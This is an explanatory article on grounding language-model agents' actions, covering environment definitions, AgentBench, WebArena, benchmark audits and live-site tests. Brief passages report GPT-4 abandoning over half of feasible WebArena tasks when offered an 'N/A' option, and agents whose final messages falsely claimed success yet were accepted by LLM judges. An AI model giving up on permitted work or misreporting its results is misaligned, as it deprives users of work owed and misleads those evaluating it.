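# Grounding agents' actions in websites, operating systems, databases and social settings

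## What it means for an agent's action to be grounded

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, connected by software to something it can act on, such as a browser, a desktop computer, a database or a person in a chat. The agent works in a loop. The model receives an observation, such as the text of a web page, and outputs an action, such as an instruction to click a link. The software carries out the action and returns the result as the next observation. The loop runs until the model outputs that the task is finished or the agent reaches a step limit.

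Action grounding means turning an intention into an action that refers to the right thing in the environment and has the intended effect there. The model contributes only text to this loop, and that text can fail to do this. For example, a model can write an instruction to press "Save" on a page that has no such button, or a correctly written command that changes somebody else's order.

### The environment, formally

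The usual definition of an environment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own attempts. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's task as a tuple of six parts, (U, S, A, O, T, R).

- U is the set of instructions, such as a request to send an order somewhere else.
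- S is the set of states. One state of the shop is the whole content of its records at a given moment, with every order, its status and its address.
- A is the action space, the set of actions the environment accepts.
- O is the set of observations, the things the agent can see.
- T is the transition function, T: S × A → S. It takes the current state and an action and gives the next state.
- R is the reward, a number (here between 0 and 1) for how well the outcome fits the instruction.

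State and observation usually differ. The agent sees one page of the shop and never the whole database, which is called partial observability. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer service benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) in which neither the agent nor the simulated customer can see the database directly. The agent reads it and writes to it only through a fixed list of tools.

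The transition function can be deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines its self-hosted websites this way. People are less predictable, so in Yao and colleagues' environment the database responds deterministically, but the customer's replies vary randomly from run to run.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) also distinguishes the environment, which consists of states, actions and transitions, from the task, which adds a reward, a starting state and a stopping condition. One environment, such as a shop, can therefore host any number of tasks.

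Xi and colleagues define the state at each step as the history of actions and observations so far. This is convenient for training because the model has only that history to go on. But it makes the state a piece of text in the model's input and leaves out the shop's records. Here, "state" always means the condition of the environment itself, regardless of what the agent knows about it.

### Three uses of "grounding"

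Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) complained in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that language researchers use "grounding" for almost any link between text and data or images. Three uses matter for agents.

The oldest sense of grounding concerns meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself, rather than only to the people reading them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. He proposed tying elementary symbols to categories learned from the senses. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) raised a similar concern about language models. They ranked sources of learning in five widening scopes (a curated corpus, the internet, perception, embodied action and social life) and argued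 that some meaning can't be learned from text alone, at any scale. For example, they think that judging whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana requires having handled all three.

A second use concerns feasibility. A language model that hears about a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help to a robot in a kitchen without one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a fixed repertoire of skills and a system, SayCan, for choosing among them. For each skill the language model estimated how likely it was to be a sensible next step towards the instruction. A separately trained function estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's present situation. SayCan multiplied the two,

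p(skill is the right next step | instruction) × p(skill succeeds | current state),

and the robot performed the skill with the highest product. Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of the resulting plans correct, against 67% when the system used the language model's estimate alone. The gap was widest on the 11 instructions that turned on the current state of the room and robot: 64% against 18%. That is seven instructions against two, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight, but it appears where the theory predicts it. The robot actually carried out 74% of the 101 instructions. A feasible, well-chosen action can still go wrong in the doing.

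The last, narrower use of "grounding" refers to locating the element that an instruction names. Zhou and colleagues let agents do this by giving either screen coordinates or an ID number that the software attaches to each element, so that `click [1582]` presses the button that the page description lists as 1582. An agent using ID numbers only has to choose from a list, while one using coordinates has to find the element's place on the screen, a skill known as visual grounding.

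An agent can be grounded in one of these senses but not another. It may know what a delivery address is but miss the button, or click the right button on an order that has already shipped. Testing an agent doesn't require settling whether the model understands the words in Harnad's sense, because a tester can check whether the parcel went to the right house. Action grounding, as defined above, covers the second and third uses and also requires that the action have the intended effect.

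### A working definition of a grounded environment

The following definition is a stipulation for the comparison of environments, and none of the works above states it in this form. An environment is grounded when it meets three conditions:

1. The agent's actions change a state that exists apart from the model's text.
2. The agent's observations depend on that state.
3. The verdict on success comes from that state.

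The first condition excludes a model that only describes what it would do, and the second excludes a recording that continues regardless of what the agent does. Zhou and colleagues object for a related reason to web tests built from saved pages, where an agent can visit only the stored states. Scoring an agent by comparing its written actions with a reference list fails the third condition, and they object to this too because a different route may reach the same goal.

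Checking whether an agent's action is grounded requires looking beyond the agent's own report. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message may report a booking, though the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Some environments only partly meet the conditions for grounding, most obviously those where the agent is trying to change another party's mind.

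### One address change through four interfaces

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a task from WebArena in which a shopper wants the most recent order delivered to 77 Massachusetts Avenue in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The agent has to find out which order is the most recent and whether the shop still allows a change. In the retail rules that *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reproduces, an agent may modify an order only while its status is "pending", and must check the status first. The intended change to the environment's state is only a new address on one order, but the steps needed to make it depend heavily on the interface, meaning the form in which the environment shows its state and accepts actions.

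An agent changing the address on an order through a website sees a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a structured text list of the page's elements originally made for screen readers. It has to find the list of orders, the right order, the control for changing the address, and the box to type in. Amazon's *Change Your Order Information* describes such a route, from Your Orders to Order Details to the Change link beside the relevant detail. For orders from third-party sellers, the customer must instead request a cancellation and order again.

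An agent can click in the wrong place, but it can also make the subtler error of editing the right field in the wrong record. *I realize my delivery address was wrong*, a help page from the meal company Dream Dinners, explains that the address saved in a customer's account applies to future orders, not current ones. People change the account address when they mean to correct a current order, and an agent that does the same will see a genuine confirmation message. A website responds to every click with a new page, but that page confirms only that something was saved.

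**Running a shell command.** Suppose the shop keeps each order as a text file on a server and the agent types commands into a terminal. The agent needs the correct file path and field name rather than the location of a button, and if the command works by search and replace, it also needs the exact form of the old address. When the standard replacement tool `sed` edits a file in place, it prints nothing if the edit succeeds, and it also prints nothing and reports no error if its pattern matches nothing. A pattern that matches too much may overwrite the billing address without warning, so a careful agent reads the file again after the edit.

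An agent can also act on a website by calling its API, the interface it offers to other programs. Song and colleagues compared this approach with browsing on WebArena's tasks. Their browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks, an agent that called APIs completed 29.2%, about twice as many, and an agent that could do both completed 38.9%. In one task, counting a user's contributions to a software project, the browsing agent scrolled until it reached its 15-step limit and then answered zero, while the API agent needed three lines of code. These results are for 2024 models. Although the goals and websites were the same, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because the API agents had written documentation and the researchers had to create some of the APIs for one website with limited support.

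**Writing an SQL UPDATE.** SQL is the standard language for querying and changing databases. The agent might write:

`UPDATE orders SET address = '77 Massachusetts Ave, Cambridge, MA' WHERE order_id = 1042;`

To change the address on an order in a shop's database, an agent must specify the right table, column and row. If it leaves out the WHERE clause, the statement gives every order the same address. The database typically returns the number of rows changed, which helps the agent catch some mistakes. Zero means the condition matched no rows, and four thousand means the statement changed far more than it should have. But the agent would see a count of one whether it updated the right order or the wrong one.

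Changing the right row may not be enough either. In a case from *Mix-Ecom* (2025), a test of shopping assistants, the parcel was already in transit, and the rules required changes to the parcel's status, the courier's address and the address on the order. The assistant failed because it changed only the first two. A database also may not enforce the shop's policy, so an UPDATE to a shipped order may succeed even if the policy forbids it. Yao and colleagues deliberately built some rules into their tools, so that an unknown payment method produces an error, and left the agent to follow others on its own.

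An agent that has no access to the records must write to a clerk who does and persuade them to change an order. It needs to establish who can make the change, what proof of identity that person wants, and whether they both mean the same order. Chandu and colleagues call this last part dynamic grounding, in which the parties build shared understanding by asking and confirming. In static grounding, by contrast, the system just links a query to data that everyone takes as given. In a *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) dialogue, a service agent in the clerk's role changes the address on a pending order, then asks whether to update the customer's default address too. Without the question, the customer could easily have assumed either that the default would change or that it would stay the same.

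The clerk may misunderstand, refuse, or report a change that never happened. The agent learns about the state only from what the clerk writes back.

*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) took 18 retail tasks from τ-bench and changed who held the tools while keeping the goals and scoring fixed. Averaged over four OpenAI models, success was 0.83 when the agent used the tools itself, 0.74 when it had to go through a single intermediary who held all the tools, and 0.45 when six participants each held some of them and did not announce which. The first drop is too small to establish with 18 tasks. The second is large on average but varies widely between models. Success fell by 0.63 for the oldest model, GPT-5.2, and by 0.11 for the newest, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose interval included zero. Of the 118 failures in the six-person version, 94 ended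 without the agent attempting to change the records.

So an agent seems to have only modest difficulty dealing with one known, cooperative clerk, and more when it must find out whom to ask. But language models played all the participants, so Hsu and Lu cannot tell whether a failure came from a badly worded request or a bad simulated reply.

### How researchers score and train agents

A trajectory is the record of an agent's observations and actions in one attempt. A state-based check mostly doesn't use the trajectory. It is a program that inspects the environment after the agent has finished and compares, for example, the address on the order with the one the shopper gave. The check is fast and repeatable, and its result doesn't depend on how the agent words its messages. But Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could pass their database comparison after skipping a confirmation that the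 rules require. Some tests therefore examine the actions as well. One scenario in *MANTRA* (2026) involves a request for a new address and has two checks, one that the agent looks up the order and another that it does not call the tool for changing the address.

Checks are software and contain bugs. *EDGEGEN* (2026) reproduces a generated retail test that requires the agent to enter a street address in the order number field, so an agent that did the job properly would fail.

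When a program can't check whether a result is good, researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the agent's behaviour or output. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether free-form answers matched a reference, so that "2h58min" and "2:58" could both count. Anthropic's guide describes LLM judges as flexible but inconsistent from run to run, and as needing calibration against human graders. A binary score is the share of tasks the agent completed in full, while a partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passed in each task. An agent that finds the right order but never saves the change gets credit only under partial scoring.

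Because people are slow and expensive, a user simulator usually plays the customer in test conversations. The simulator is another language model with hidden instructions. Its replies and the agent's choices both vary, so researchers run each task several times. According to Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

The harness is the software that gives a model observations, runs its actions and limits its steps and tools. Every published score reflects both the model and the harness. Anthropic reports, in an engineering post on long-running applications, that harness design substantially affects how well coding agents work. The browsing agent that answered zero after 15 steps might have found its number if the harness had allowed more steps.

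The same environments are also used to train models. In trajectory fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate recorded trajectories, usually those of a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes actions from high-reward trajectories more probable. Formally, Xi and colleagues maximise the expected reward over the trajectories the model produces. A faulty check does more damage in training than in a test, because its errors affect what the model learns.

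Held-in environments appear in training, while held-out environments appear only at test time. The distinction matters because an agent can improve by learning details specific to one shop. An agent that learned in training that the address link is under Order Details has an advantage in that shop, but perhaps none in a shop it must operate through SQL.

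## AgentBench: eight environments behind one text interface

Most early benchmarks for language-model agents covered a single environment. Liu, Yu and colleagues' *AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 models in each of eight environments through one text interface, using prompting alone.

Five of the environments were new: a Linux shell, a MySQL database, a knowledge graph (a store of facts as links between entities), a fish-themed card game, and lateral-thinking puzzles. According to THUDM's *AgentBench* code repository, the other three came from published datasets: the household tasks from ALFWorld, the shopping tasks from WebShop, and the web browsing tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded sessions on real websites. Two of the new environments reuse older material. The database questions come largely from five earlier collections of questions about tables, and the card game comes from a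 student competition at Tsinghua University.

AgentBench presents each environment as a conversation. The software sends the instruction and each later observation as user messages, and the model replies with a thought and an action. The prompt usually includes a worked example. Once the conversation passes about 3,500 tokens (pieces of words), the software drops the oldest exchanges and inserts a notice of how many it dropped.

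| Environment | What the agent writes | Score | Average over 27 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Bash commands or an answer | Success rate | 10.8 |
| Database | SQL statements or an answer | Success rate | 13.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Calls to seven query tools | Overlap with the correct answers (F1) | 13.9 |
| Card game | A fish, a move and a target | 70% win rate, 30% damage dealt | 12.0 |
| Puzzles | Yes-or-no questions | Share of plot points guessed | 3.5 |
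| Household | Short commands | Success rate | 13.0 |
| Web shopping | A search or a click | Average reward | 30.7 |
| Web browsing | A page element and an operation | Share of steps matching the recording | 11.6 |

Not all eight environments fully meet the three conditions for a grounded environment. The agent can read the knowledge graph but not change it. In web browsing, the software compares each of the agent's steps with a recorded one, so the agent's choices don't change any website. In the puzzles, GPT-3.5 both answers the agent's questions and judges its progress.

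### A shell task and a database task

For each shell task, the software starts a fresh Ubuntu system and runs a script to set up the necessary files and users. The agent may take one of three actions per turn: `bash` followed by commands in a code block, `finish` when a job is done, or `answer(...)` to answer a question.

In the prompt's worked example, the agent has to find how many files are in the directory `/etc`. It first runs `ls /etc`, but the list of names is too long and gets cut short. It then runs `ls -1 /etc | wc -l`, which counts the lines instead of printing them. The system returns 220, and the agent ends with `answer(220)`. However, `ls` also lists subdirectories and skips hidden files, so 220 is the number of visible entries rather than the number of files.

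The check is a chain of scripts f₁, f₂, … fₙ. Each receives the agent's answer o₀ and the outputs of the scripts before it:

oₖ = fₖ(o₀, o₁, …, oₖ₋₁)

The agent succeeds only if every script exits without an error. Some tasks require the agent to change the system rather than give an answer, for example by making all files read-only except the user's own. For these tasks, the scripts inspect the system. The agent has eight turns by default.

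The database prompt is stricter. On each turn the agent must write either `Action: Operation` with one SQL statement in a code block or `Action: Answer` with a list of final answers. A reply that fits neither pattern fails the task at once.

Liu and colleagues print a log of Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, trying to find how many wins Dunfermline Athletic had, given fewer than two appearances in the final. The prompt supplies the name of a football table, Scottish Challenge Cup Finalists, and its column headings. Claude 2 first requested the column Total final appearances without the backticks that MySQL needs around names with spaces. The database returned a syntax error that quoted the query from the word "appearances" onwards. Claude 2 added backticks to the column name and got a second error at "Cup Finalists", because the table's name also has spaces. With backticks around both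 names, the query returned 1. The printed log ends there, before Claude 2 has looked up the number of wins or submitted an answer.

For questions like this one, a program compares the final answer with a stored one, ignoring order and accepting 5.0 for 5. For insertions and updates, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole table and compares it with the hash of the table that the correct statement produces. Unlike a row count, this catches an UPDATE to the wrong row.

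### WebShop and ALFWorld

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates a shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 instructions, each describing a target product. The site has four kinds of page: search, results, item and item details. On the search page the agent can only enter a query, and on the other pages it can only press one of the listed buttons. The site is deterministic, and the attempt ends when the agent buys something.

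A program then scores the purchase against attributes that the agent never sees:

reward = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The factor r_type lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product, since different products can share an attribute, as butter and plant-based meat may both be "cruelty-free". One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers under $90 that are good in rain and have puffy soles. These requirements are two attributes, one option and a price, so a pair that is wrong only in colour earns 0.75, even though a real customer would probably return it.

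AgentBench reports the average reward, which is much higher than the share of perfect purchases. Yao and colleagues tested a fixed rule that searches for the full text of the instruction and buys the first result without choosing any options. Its average reward was 45.6 out of 100, but it made a perfect purchase only 9.6% of the time. Human experts averaged 82.1 and made a perfect purchase 59.6% of the time. GPT-4's 61.1 in AgentBench is therefore less impressive than it looks, although the two tests used different samples of instructions.

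ALFWorld is a text version of ALFRED, a simulated house in which a virtual robot sees images and moves in small steps. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it by describing each scene in a formal planning language and generating a text game from that description. It has six types of task, such as putting a clean bar of soap on a countertop or heating something and putting it away. The dataset has 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in rooms that appear in training, and 134 in new rooms.

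At the start the agent gets a list of the furniture, but it has to go to a cabinet and open it to learn what is inside. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten commands: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. One command can stand for several robot movements. If a command fails or changes nothing, the game returns "Nothing happens" without a reason.

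AgentBench uses only the text version, which leaves out a lot of the difficulty. Shridhar and colleagues trained their own agent in text, and the best version completed 35% of tasks in new rooms in text but 10% in the visual house. With perfect object recognition and movement, it completed 26% in the visual house, so most of the loss came from seeing and moving.

### Combining eight scores into one

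A plain average would favour models that do well in web shopping, where scores run high. Liu and colleagues instead divided each score by the average that the 27 models achieved in that environment, then averaged the eight results:

overall score = (1/8) × Σ (score in environment i / average score in environment i)

GPT-4 scored 78.0 in the household environment, six times the average of 13.0, so this result counts as 6.0 in its overall score. Its 61.1 in shopping counts as only 2.0. Its overall score of 4.01 means that it did about four times as well as the average model in the test, not that it completed a particular share of the tasks.

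The weights are still fixed at values based on the 2023 averages, so an environment counts for more if the models tested then, most of them weak, scored poorly on it. One point in the puzzles counts almost nine times as much as one in shopping. Nearly a fifth of GPT-4's total comes from the card game, which has only 20 test samples.

This choice doesn't affect the ranking of the leading models, since a plain average puts the top five of the 27 in the same order. The bigger problem is that a model can score well overall despite doing poorly in one environment. The conference version, Liu, Yu and colleagues' *AgentBench* (2024), added Claude 3 Opus, which scored 3.11 overall against 2.49 for Claude 2. But in shopping Claude 3 Opus got 27.9 and Claude 2 got 61.4, a gap that lowers the newer model's overall score by only 0.14 points.

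### The gap and the failures of 2023

In the first version, the eight commercial models averaged 2.15 and the open models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.51. The best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96, lower than every commercial model. Size alone didn't help much. Llama 2 scored 0.77 with 13 billion parameters and 0.78 with 70 billion.

Liu and colleagues also sorted attempts by how they ended. "Invalid format" means the software couldn't parse the agent's reply, and "invalid action" means it parsed the reply but the action wasn't permitted. The step-limit category also includes attempts in which the agent began repeating itself. The table shows the percentage of attempts in each category, averaged over all models.

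| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Step limit | Context limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Household | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
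| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

Only two older OpenAI models, with 2,048-token context windows, hit the context limit. Open models produced more invalid formats than commercial ones (10.4% versus 6.0%) and more invalid actions (13.6% versus 4.6%). They also ran out of steps more often.

Three quarters of shell attempts ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so most shell failures were attempts that ended normally with a wrong answer or a wrong change.

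### Later versions

The 2024 version made all the data public, including the test set that the 2023 version had kept private, which makes it easier for test tasks to end up in training data. In August 2024 the group released VisualAgentBench, which has five environments for models that can process images. AgentBench FC followed in October 2025. It keeps the shell, database, knowledge graph, household and shop environments, but replaces the written action formats with function calls, the structured requests that current models learn to produce when using tools.

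*AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used these five environments for reinforcement learning and reported an unweighted average of success rates. GPT-5 scored 52.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 58.2. After training in the five environments, an open model with 3 billion parameters reached 60.0, and one with 32 billion rose from 37.2 to 70.4. The old gap between commercial and open models thus disappears when the open model is trained in the test environments, but these scores are little evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

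### How much of the score is format?

A common text format makes it easy to run any model in any environment, and models that face the same prompt and rules in one environment are reasonably comparable. Comparisons between environments are much harder to justify, partly because the software treats malformed replies differently in each. The database environment fails them immediately, the card game allows five tries, and the shop does nothing and waits for another action. In the household environment, the software is supposed to substitute the permitted action with the most similar wording.

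That substitution may have caused trouble of its own. In one log GPT-3.5, standing at cabinet 1, asked to examine cabinet 2, and the game replied that cabinet 1 was closed. The model apologised and went back to opening and closing cabinet 1 until the attempt ended. The likeliest explanation is that the software swapped in "examine cabinet 1", although it can't have made such swaps every time. When GPT-4 wrote that it had found no soap and the task had failed, it got only "Nothing happens". (It then checked the countertop, where the soap was.)

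The effect on scores can be large. Average success was similar in the shell (10.8%) and the database (13.0%), but among attempts that ended normally, it was roughly 14% in the shell and 34% in the database. Part of that difference is selection, because models that can follow a format are probably better at SQL too. Still, the raw database score seems to depend heavily on the rule against retries.

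Following a format matters to grounding because a command that the software can't parse changes nothing. Some format errors are also more than cosmetic. When asked to set a team's capacity to 45,000, GPT-4 omitted the action label and wrote a textbook UPDATE template with placeholder names, so even a more lenient parser would have had nothing useful to run. But most real software returns an error and lets the agent try again, and Claude 2's two failed queries show how much a model can do with that feedback.

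Later results also suggest that scores depend on the interface. In 2023, GPT-4 completed 78% of household tasks when given a worked example for each type of task. In Zhang and colleagues' function-calling version, GPT-5 completed 65.4% and GPT-4o 28.3%. The new interface and the apparent removal of the worked examples are a more plausible cause than a decline in OpenAI's models, though the test tasks may also differ. Training can also make a model depend on one wording. When Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed AgentBench's actions in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, several models trained on AgentBench trajectories lost nearly all of their shopping score.

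## WebArena: working copies of websites, checked by their contents

AgentBench took its web browsing tasks from *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of recorded browser sessions. Paid crowd workers proposed tasks on 137 popular websites and carried them out while a tool recorded each step. The 2,350 tasks kept after a check of the recordings average 7.3 actions each. An action pairs a page element, such as a search box, with an operation (click, type or select). The dataset also stores a snapshot of every page in each recording, so a test doesn't need the live website.

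At each step, the model receives the task, the current snapshot and the recorded actions so far, and predicts the next action. A step is correct if both the element and the operation match the recording, and a task is correct only if every step is. The model with the highest step score, a fine-tuned version of Google's Flan-T5, got 52.0% of steps and 5.2% of tasks right on websites that appeared in its training data. On new websites, it got 38.9% of steps right when the subject area was familiar and 39.6% when it wasn't. Deng and colleagues infer that unfamiliar layouts are harder than unfamiliar subjects.

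The crowd worker might have found a hotel by typing a city into the search box, while the agent clicks the city in a list of destinations. Both routes lead to the same hotel on the real site, but the agent's click doesn't match the recording, so it fails the step and therefore the task. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and accept equivalent elements on the same page, but *ScribeAgent* (2024), which describes a web agent trained on recorded workflows, lists mismatches that remained. An element nested deeper in the page code counts as wrong even if it does the same thing. ScribeAgent also clicks on a text box before typing, as most people would, whereas the recorded step is to type immediately.

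Recordings can flatter an agent too. Every step starts from the correct history, so the agent never has to recover from its own mistakes.

### Four websites in containers

Zhou and colleagues avoided recordings by running real website software on the tester's own machines. They went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, picked out the four most common kinds of site, and set up one of each:

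- a shop with about 90,000 products, running on Adobe's Magento software;
- a forum with 127,390 posts from 95 Reddit communities;
- a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share and review code, with 300 projects;
- the administration pages of a Magento store, where the owner manages orders, products and reviews.

WebArena also includes a map of the northeastern United States, an offline English Wikipedia, user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad. WebShop, by comparison, has only one simplified shop.

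The software logs the agent in as a particular user on each site. In the shop, the user is a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, so an instruction can refer to "my" last purchase. On the administration pages, the user is an owner with full access.

Each site comes as a Docker image, a package containing the site's code, database and content. To reset a site, the tester deletes the running copy and starts another from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. One agent's posts and orders therefore needn't affect the next agent's test.

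Zhou and colleagues wrote 241 task templates and filled them in to make 812 tasks. For example, the template "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one" becomes a different task for each pair of sites. Variants of one template can differ a lot in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" requires copying one code project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires repeating that operation many times. In one analysis of 61 templates, GPT-4 completed every variant of only four.

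The agent sees the page's address, the list of open tabs and the content of the current tab. The tester chooses whether that content appears as page code, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. The tree is much shorter than the code because it keeps only elements that matter for displaying the page, each with its role, text and properties. A line in the tree might be `[1757] button 'Add to Cart'`. The agent can click, hover, type, press key combinations, scroll, switch tabs and go to an address. In the 2023 tests, the software ended an attempt after 30 actions, or earlier if the agent kept repeating itself or produced three invalid actions in a row.

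### From an instruction to a verdict

One WebArena task reads, "Post to ask 'whether I need a car in NYC'". The instruction doesn't name a site or a section. The agent has to open the forum, find the New York section, open the form for a new post, fill it in and submit it. It then issues a `stop` action.

The checking program looks up the address of the latest post, opens the page and extracts the post's text. The address must contain "/f/nyc", which shows that the post is in the right section, and the text must contain "a car in NYC". For other tasks, the program may query the site's database or its API. The agent can take any route to the result, which avoids the main fault of the recordings.

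The check still only approximates the instruction. A post that read "You'd be mad to keep a car in NYC" would pass, and "Do I need a car in New York?" would fail, although only the second asks the question.

Many tasks ask for information and leave the site unchanged, so the program scores the agent's answer instead. If the task is to name the customer with the most cancellations, the answer must be exactly "Samantha Jones". If the task is to find the name and email address for a phone number, the answer must include "Sean Miller" and his email address, but it can also include any other text. An agent that listed every customer's name and email address would therefore pass this check. GPT-4 scores free-form answers, and its judgments matched those of Zhou and colleagues on 39 of 40 examples.

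Some tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, the shop doesn't publish a contact number, so the correct response to a request for it is "N/A".

### Scores since 2023

Five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24% of them, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. About half their failures came from misreading the request, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time, or from leaving something out.

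The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told GPT-4 to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible lowered the score to 11.70%, because the agent gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks.

Scores are now about five times as high. *OpAgent* (2026) reports 71.6% for a system in which Gemini 3 Pro plans and reviews the work while a fine-tuned Qwen model locates elements on the page. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 73.6% for a 27-billion-parameter model. WebTactix leads Steel.dev's leaderboard with 74.3%, but that figure leaves out 13 of the 812 tasks. It completed 73.2% of the full set.

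These figures are close to the students' 78%, but they are only roughly comparable. OpAgent's developers wrote a set of tips for each website, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new website. The Qwen team corrected some of the reference answers and checks, according to the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes a rival model.

*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer test, leaves more room for improvement. The best result within 50 steps was 62.3%, shared by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. A third, OpenCode, reached 60.3% with the open-weight model Kimi 3.1 Pro. All the coding agents did best on communication tasks, where Codex completed 81.8%.

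### What the audits changed

*WebArena Verified* audits all 812 original tasks. It keeps the websites, clarifies ambiguous instructions and replaces the checks. ServiceNow's documentation, *WebArena-Verified*, illustrates the new checks with a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent must reply in a fixed structure that gives the type of task (retrieving, changing or navigating), whether the agent succeeded, and the data. In the sample log, the agent answered 12, 7, 5, 9 and 5, writing some months in full and abbreviating others. The checking program converts the months to one form before comparing them with the expected answer, so it doesn't need a language model to judge the wording.

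The new checks also use a network trace, a log of the browser's requests and the status of each reply. Testers can rescore an old attempt from this log without running the website again. The trace is good evidence that a change went through, but it is less direct than reading the changed record.

The original checks passed some failed attempts and missed some successful ones. ServiceNow gives the example of an agent that should retrieve some data but only opens the page where the data is. The original check passed this attempt because it tested only which page the agent had reached. *Environment Maps* (2026) compared the two approaches and also found that original-style checks passed some attempts with formatting errors or invented information. On the one agent that *WebArena Verified* evaluated, the new checks reduced missed successes by about 11%.

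Human reviewers can also correct the program's verdicts. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a review covering 165 of the tasks, which GPT-5.5 attempted under four combinations of prompt and step limit. For each task, the reviewers see the screenshots, the actions and the final response on one page, and record a verdict, the kind of failure and the first step that went wrong.

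WebArena's original checks can miss many successful attempts. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures from AgentRewardBench, a collection of agent attempts with human verdicts. People judged that Claude 3.7 had succeeded in 55.1% of its WebArena attempts, while the checks passed 30.8%. For Llama 3.3, a weaker model, the figures were 22.4% and 18.4%. The checks missed the most successes for the two best of the four models, so they also understated the differences between models. When the checks did pass an attempt, human reviewers agreed only 79% of the time.

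A score in the mid-70s on the original checks may therefore be nearer to the test's ceiling than it looks. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* quotes lower scores on the audited version, 63.4% and 67.6% for the mini and Pro versions of one model. These are not the agents that were scored on the original checks, so we can't tell from the two sets of scores how much the audit changed the results.

Agents still have some difficulty with tasks that require changing a site's contents. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* selects tasks that agents often fail. The hardest categories involve several steps of filling in forms or updating data, while the easiest involve only browsing. The subset has 258 tasks in the documentation but 137 in the audit's abstract, so a score on it is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

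### The same agents on live websites

Copied websites lack the changing advertisements and bot-blocking systems of live ones, so several benchmarks use live sites instead. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of around 90% on the most popular of these benchmarks, WebVoyager, which covers 15 websites.

Xue and colleagues doubted that agents were so capable. They built a deliberately simple agent that typed a query into Google, clicked on a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks. They also found that WebVoyager's LLM judge tended to accept agents' final messages, even when they were false.

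Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They first checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, which was then about two years old, and found that 47% had become impossible or had an outdated recording. They kept or rewrote some of the rest, took others from a related dataset and wrote 75 new ones. The simple search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample.

For the main experiment, the researchers started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google. At least two people then judged every attempt from its screenshots and actions. The researchers also built an automatic judge, WebJudge, which lists the task's requirements, selects the screenshots relevant to them, and gives a verdict based on those screenshots and the list of actions. It does not use the agent's closing message. The table shows percentages, with WebJudge running on OpenAI's o4-mini.

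| Agent | Success, human verdict | Success, WebJudge | Agreement on individual attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 30.0 | 85.3 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 27.0 | 86.3 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 26.0 | 89.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 47.3 | 82.3 |
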